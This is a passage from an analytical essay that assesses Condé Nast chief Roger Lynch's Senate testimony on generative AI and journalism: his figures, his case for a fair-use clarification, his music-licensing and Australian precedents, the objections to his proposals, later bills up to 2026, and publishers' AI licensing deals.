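Lynch also supported his warning with two much larger numbers. The 60% share of digital advertising held by Google, Amazon and Meta includes ads that no newspaper could have sold, such as those shoppers see while browsing Amazon. The figure shows that publishers face strong competition for advertising, but it isn't evidence of whether anyone copied their articles.

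The estimate of $11.9 billion to $13.9 billion a year came from academic researchers and the Brattle Group, an economics consultancy. It covered what Facebook and Google Search would have to pay under the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, a bill to let publishers bargain with them jointly. The payment would be for the value that news adds to search results and Facebook feeds, and had nothing to do with AI. The platforms didn't owe it, because Congress hadn't passed the bill.

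Hawley later asked whether technology companies could use generative AI to divert advertising money from Condé Nast. Lynch didn't answer the question, instead citing the same two figures and the 2023 job cuts. He added that all this happened before generative AI was publicly accessible, but ChatGPT came out in 2022, before the job cuts.

Elsewhere in those replies, he gave the more telling example that some publishers reportedly lost more than 80% of their traffic from Facebook when it demoted news in 2023. This supports his broader complaint about depending on a few platforms, but it also suggests that some of the 2023 job cuts had a cause unrelated to AI.

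### Whether opting out helps

Lynch called the AI companies' talk of opt-outs "misleading" because they had already trained their models on his company's articles, and because a publisher that wanted to stay out of AI search would have to leave ordinary search too. He told the senators that most digital publishers get half or more of their traffic from search engines.

His first reason still holds. According to PPC Land, Google told Britain's competition regulator that it could not feasibly remove content added to a model before the publisher opted out.

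Lynch was right on the second point, which was about AI output. Press Gazette had corrected him by pointing to the separate controls that Google and Bing already offered, but Google's control covered training, which Condé Nast was already blocking. Publishers went on facing the same choice with AI Overviews until 2026, according to The Next Web's *UK forces Google to let publishers opt out of AI search results*.

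That has now changed. On 3 June 2026 the British regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, ordered Google to give publishers effective control over the use of their search content in generative AI (CMA, *Google search publisher conduct requirement*, 2026). By 31 August Google was rolling out the new control worldwide (Schwartz, *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control*, 2026). Site owners can use it to keep their content out of Google's AI search features and still appear in ordinary results. Google's older control, Google-Extended, still covers AI training.

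Lynch's second reason is out of date, at least for Google, but opting out may still not help a publisher much. If The New Yorker withdraws its articles, Google can write the overview from other sites, and that overview will still appear above The New Yorker's link. Agarwal and Sen therefore doubt that opting out alone would bring back much traffic, and they worry that it might eventually hurt a site's position in ordinary results. Southern (2026) noted in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* that Google first offered the choice without the click data a publisher would need to make it.

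The closest real-world test is discouraging. Zhao and Berman found that about 75% of the top news publishers had blocked AI crawlers, beginning in mid-2023. Within six weeks of blocking them, large publishers' weekly visits fell by about 7% relative to publishers that hadn't. Some of the lost visits could have been bots, but a separate panel of human readers showed a fall of similar size, though that estimate was less precise. These publishers were blocking crawlers before AI Overviews existed, so the result may not apply to Google's new control.

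## A clarification from Congress and a market in licences

Lynch wanted Congress to add one sentence to copyright law. According to his written statement, reprinted by InPublishing, it would say that "the use of copyrighted content in conjunction with commercial Gen AI" needs a licence and is not fair use. When Hawley asked him at the hearing how to set up a licensing system, Lynch replied that after such a clarification "the free market will take care of the rest", as Tobitt quotes him.

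### What the sentence would do

The written wording is very broad. If a New Yorker reporter got hold of a drug company's internal memos and uploaded them to a commercial chatbot to search them, she would be using copyrighted content in conjunction with commercial generative AI, so on a literal reading she would need the company's permission. Lynch surely didn't intend that. His spoken version covered only the use of publishers' content for training and output, but it would leave out novelists and photographers.

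Removing the fair use defence for output would not affect a chatbot answer that reports only an article's facts in new words, because such an answer doesn't infringe copyright. To charge for it, publishers would need a new right over summaries of their reporting, which is a much bigger request than a clarification.

Lynch considered licensing "already the law", but he asked for legislation because he thought legal doubt favoured the AI companies. "They need that clarity now," he wrote to Hawley. His reasoning is coherent, and evidence from the market partly supports it. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, says the market in training data has grown slowly because nobody wants to pay for something a court might soon declare free. But legal doubt can also lead a company to pay if it fears losing in court.

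The word "clarify" was easier to defend in January 2024, before any court had ruled on generative AI training. Two federal judges have since found such training to be fair use, so Congress would be overturning their reasoning if it enacted Lynch's sentence.

Lynch's proposed clarification also might not cover models that companies have already trained, even though he complained that opt-outs came too late for these. Under *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), courts presume that a new statute doesn't apply to past conduct unless Congress clearly says so, and Lynch proposed no such language. Publishers would argue that the clarification only states what the law always was, while AI companies would argue that it changed the law. The two sides would then be back in court, which Lynch wanted to avoid.

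AI companies replace their models often, so they would soon need licences for new training anyway. Until then, an established company could keep selling a model it had trained without paying for licences, while a new rival would have to pay from the start. Lynch made much the same complaint about opt-outs.

### The music comparison

Lynch's main evidence for the free market was music. ASCAP and BMI license the public performance of songs, meaning the words and melody and not any particular recording. The system works roughly like this:

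1. Songwriters and music publishers let ASCAP or BMI license their songs along with everyone else's.
2. A radio station, bar or streaming service buys a blanket licence, often for a percentage of its revenue, and can then play anything in the catalogue.
3. ASCAP or BMI estimates what customers played, deducts its costs and divides the rest among the owners.

Nobody has to negotiate song by song. According to Akin Gump, Lynch told Hawley that this makes licensing simpler for all content producers, not just large companies.

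But this is not much of a free market. Thousands of competitors selling through one agent at one price look a lot like a cartel, and the Justice Department brought antitrust cases against both ASCAP and BMI in 1941. They have operated under court-supervised settlements, called consent decrees, ever since. They must license any music user who applies, and if the two sides can't agree on a fee, a federal judge sets it.

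Pandora's history shows how much this matters. Several large music publishers tried to withdraw their digital rights from ASCAP so they could bargain with Pandora directly. In 2013 a judge ruled that ASCAP still had to license their songs to Pandora. The next year she set Pandora's fee at 1.85% of revenue, although ASCAP had wanted it to rise to 3%.

Pandora built its internet radio service on a compulsory licence for recordings. Record companies could not refuse a service that followed the rules, and a panel of three judges, the Copyright Royalty Board, set the price. Pandora later signed direct deals with record companies as it moved into on-demand streaming. All of this happened before Lynch took over in 2017, but he held the business up as a model.

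Music licensing is good evidence that one body can license millions of works, but it doesn't show that a free market would create such a body and keep its prices reasonable. If news publishers formed their own ASCAP, they might well face similar duties and lose the right to refuse a customer, which all three industry witnesses wanted to keep. Sling TV is a better precedent for Lynch because it negotiated privately for its channels, but it dealt with a few large media companies, not the whole web.

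### The Australian comparison

Lynch also cited Australia, where he said a law making technology platforms pay for news had brought in $140 million a year in new revenue. He told Klobuchar that publishers there had rehired journalists and that the decline in journalism jobs had stopped. Coffey agreed that jobs had risen sharply.

The law, the News Media Bargaining Code of 2021, lets the government designate a platform, which must then bargain with publishers and, if talks fail, accept an arbitrator's choice between the two sides' final offers. The government never designated a platform. Google and Facebook signed deals with publishers to avoid designation, so the money Lynch cited came from private contracts that would expire.

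On 1 March 2024, seven weeks after the hearing, Facebook's owner, Meta, announced that it would not renew its deals with Australian news publishers. The deals were reportedly worth about A$70 million a year, roughly a third of the total. That December, the Australian government proposed a charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by paying publishers.

Jarvis had warned the senators about this kind of outcome, citing Canada. Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers about $75 million in return for an exemption from a similar law, but Meta took down links to news. He said publishers lost up to a third of their traffic while Facebook lost none.

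The comparison with AI is loose, because those laws covered links and short previews, not copies of whole articles. Still, what happened in Australia and Canada shows that a platform will stop paying for news if it can manage without it. Meta has since started buying news for its AI products, presumably because an assistant is less useful if it can't answer questions about current events.

### Objections and replies

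In *Oversight of AI* (2024), a letter sent to the subcommittee on the day of the hearing, the advocacy group Public Knowledge urged Congress not to pursue a copyright solution. It argued that any change to fair use would affect every creator, including the journalists who rely on it to quote and criticise. The group expected courts to rule that AI training was fair use and thought existing law could deal with infringing output. It preferred to help local news through measures such as tax credits for hiring and advertising.

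Jarvis was more worried about who could still build AI. He praised Common Crawl, a foundation that gives researchers free access to its archive of 250 billion web pages, and was disturbed that The New York Times had demanded that its articles be removed. When Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked him about fair use, he warned that having to license everything could hurt small open-source projects. Lynch's restriction to "commercial" AI would protect some academic work but not startups.

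The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in support of OpenAI, made a similar point about competition. It argued that perhaps only the largest technology companies could afford licence fees, and that most of the benefit would go to "legacy media outlets" because they have published so much. Publishers can fairly reply to the first argument that a fee set as a percentage of revenue, as in music, would cost a startup very little until it succeeded. The second is probably true, but it is a strange complaint, because if companies pay for the writing they use, whoever wrote more of it will get more.

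The hardest objection is about scale. Sag accepts that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does at ASCAP, but says it won't work for billions. The publicized deals cover a tiny fraction of what is needed to train the most advanced models. Copyright applies automatically to almost every blog post and forum comment, and nobody could find most of the people who wrote them. Lynch's examples, from ASCAP to Getty Images, involve owners who have signed up with an agent. Condé Nast is easy to find, but Lynch's written rule would cover everyone else too.

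An AI company could train only on what it managed to license, though its models would be somewhat worse. Or Congress could create a compulsory licence that also covered missing owners, but no industry witness was asking for one, and Jarvis had opposed the idea in comments to the Copyright Office. The objection is much weaker for RAG, because a chatbot answering a question about this morning's news fetches only a handful of pages from identifiable publishers.

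Public Knowledge predicted that only the biggest news organisations would get licensing deals. The Open Markets Institute, which supported licensing, replied in effect in *The Center for Journalism & Liberty at Open Markets Submits Written Testimony* that unlicensed use would make the industry's existing inequalities worse. Both could be right, because a small paper may get little from licensing and still be better off than with nothing.

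### What Congress has done

Hawley left the hearing worried that fair use would become "the exception that swallows the rule", according to Complete Music Update's *US Congress told to clarify AI training is not fair use* (2024). In July 2025 he and Blumenthal introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025). The bill would create a right to sue anyone who uses a person's data, including copyrighted work that the person generated, without "express, prior consent". Training counts as a use, and so does output substantially derived from the work. A successful plaintiff could recover at least $1,000, or three times the profits from the use if that is more, plus punitive damages. The bill doesn't mention fair use, but the National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) concluded that it would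 make the defence effectively meaningless.

The bill suits Condé Nast poorly, though, because only individuals can sue. It also requires the consent of the individual whose work it is, but does not specify that this person must own the copyright. A New Yorker staff writer might therefore be able to sue over an article that belongs to the magazine, even if the magazine had already licensed it to the AI company.

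Blackburn's draft is closer to what Lynch requested. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the draft would make clear that unauthorised copying to train or develop AI is not fair use. That summary doesn't mention articles fetched to answer a question, so the draft may not cover RAG. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a think tank critique, lists the fair use clause among the provisions it says would badly damage American technological leadership.

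Two other bills would require disclosure instead of permission. The TRAIN Act, led by Senator Peter Welch, would let copyright owners subpoena records of what a company used in training. The CLEAR Act, from Senators Adam Schiff and John Curtis, would make developers report the copyrighted works in their training data to the Copyright Office. Both bills would help publishers sue, as Coffey had asked, but neither would settle whether those lawsuits should succeed.

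The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) took nearly the opposite position from Lynch's. The administration said it believes training on copyrighted material is legal, and asked Congress not to affect how the courts decide the question. But it suggested letting copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability, as long as the law doesn't specify when or whether a licence is required. Baker Botts' *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* explains that such bargaining might otherwise raise antitrust concerns. AI companies could still decline to bargain under the exemption.

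| Proposal | Permission needed for training? | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Yes, from individuals | Introduced July 2025, sent to committee |
| TRAIN Act | No, disclosure only | Reintroduced July 2025 |
| CLEAR Act | No, disclosure only | Introduced February 2026 |
| Blackburn draft | Yes | Discussion draft, released March 2026 |
| White House framework | Left to the courts | Recommendations to Congress, March 2026 |

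The Senate Judiciary Committee separately approved one part of Blackburn's package, the NO FAKES Act, on 18 June 2026 (Ripon Advance, *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act*, 2026), but that bill protects people's voices and likenesses and doesn't cover the licensing of articles. On 26 November, Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, still described copyright as unsettled and thought the next Congress might be the first to act. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass will expire when its term ends in early January and will have to be reintroduced.

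### The market that formed anyway

In August 2024, seven months after Lynch testified, Condé Nast signed a multi-year agreement with OpenAI without waiting for Congress to act. The agreement lets OpenAI show material from Condé Nast's magazines in ChatGPT and in its search product. The companies didn't disclose the price. In 2025, Condé Nast also made a deal with Amazon for Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant.

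Condé Nast later made an AI licensing deal with Meta. Lynch told roughly 5,000 people about the deal at an internal meeting before he left for Mattel, according to *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026). One consultant told Davies that product and lifestyle journalism could support Meta's AI shopping features. That is good news for Vogue, but it remains largely unclear who will pay for investigations like Keefe's.

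In February 2025 Condé Nast and 13 other publishers also sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses, in New York. They accused Cohere of training on their articles, using RAG to deliver full copies and close summaries, and attributing invented articles to them. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the claim about summaries. She didn't decide whether Cohere had a fair use defence, but her ruling allows publishers to argue that a summary can infringe without copying word for word.

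Most licence prices are secret, and the known ones come mainly from the largest sellers. In 2024 News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, signed a five-year deal with OpenAI worth $250 million. In 2026 it signed a three-year deal with Meta worth up to $50 million a year. If Meta pays the maximum, News Corp will earn about $100 million a year from the two deals. Public Knowledge's letter cited a January 2024 report that OpenAI was offering some publishers as little as $1 million a year.

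AI licensing payments are worth more to a publisher than the same amount of advertising revenue, because the publisher has already paid for the articles. Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who has logged 99 AI deals, calls the income "gravy" in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

Publishers' deals seem to be shifting from training towards live answers. Kelly says that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, whereas training is now the emphasis in roughly 40% to 50%. These measures differ, since a deal can include training without emphasising it, but Tobitt also found that deals commonly let AI tools consult a publisher's content when answering users. Amazon pays Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express, according to use, while People Inc. has described its Meta deal as "all-you-can-eat" access for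 a flat fee.

This shift weakens the case that publishers need Lynch's clarification before they can sell anything. The Justice Department noted that publishers can sell access to live or paywalled material whether or not training is fair use. They can withhold that material, but an archive that AI companies have already copied is much harder to sell, so a rule on training would probably matter most for such archives.

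Publishers also have difficulty withholding live articles. Pachal describes data brokers that scrape websites and resell the contents to AI companies and other businesses. One estimate puts this trade at about $1 billion. Very little of that money reaches publishers, and he thinks those that find buyers have little say over the price.

The closest thing to ASCAP for news is the Internet Licensing Collective, formerly called RSL. Yahoo became its first customer, Guaglione (2026) reported in November in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*. Yahoo pays a blanket fee linked to revenue, and publishers of any size can earn a share based on how Yahoo's AI search engine, Scout, uses their work. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of the collective, says the fee structure leaves room for new companies, which would answer part of the Justice Department's objection.

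Mather Economics, a publishing analytics firm, used an economic model to estimate that collective licensing could earn publishers 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. The estimate is not based on any price an AI company has agreed to. Another scheme, ProRata, had not yet paid its publishers, as far as Kelly knew in September.

Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are in the worst position. Large ones have lawyers to negotiate for them, and small ones mostly want AI tools to help readers find them. The local papers Blumenthal asked about can join the Internet Licensing Collective, but Yahoo is much smaller in AI than OpenAI or Google, and Leeds won't disclose what it pays.
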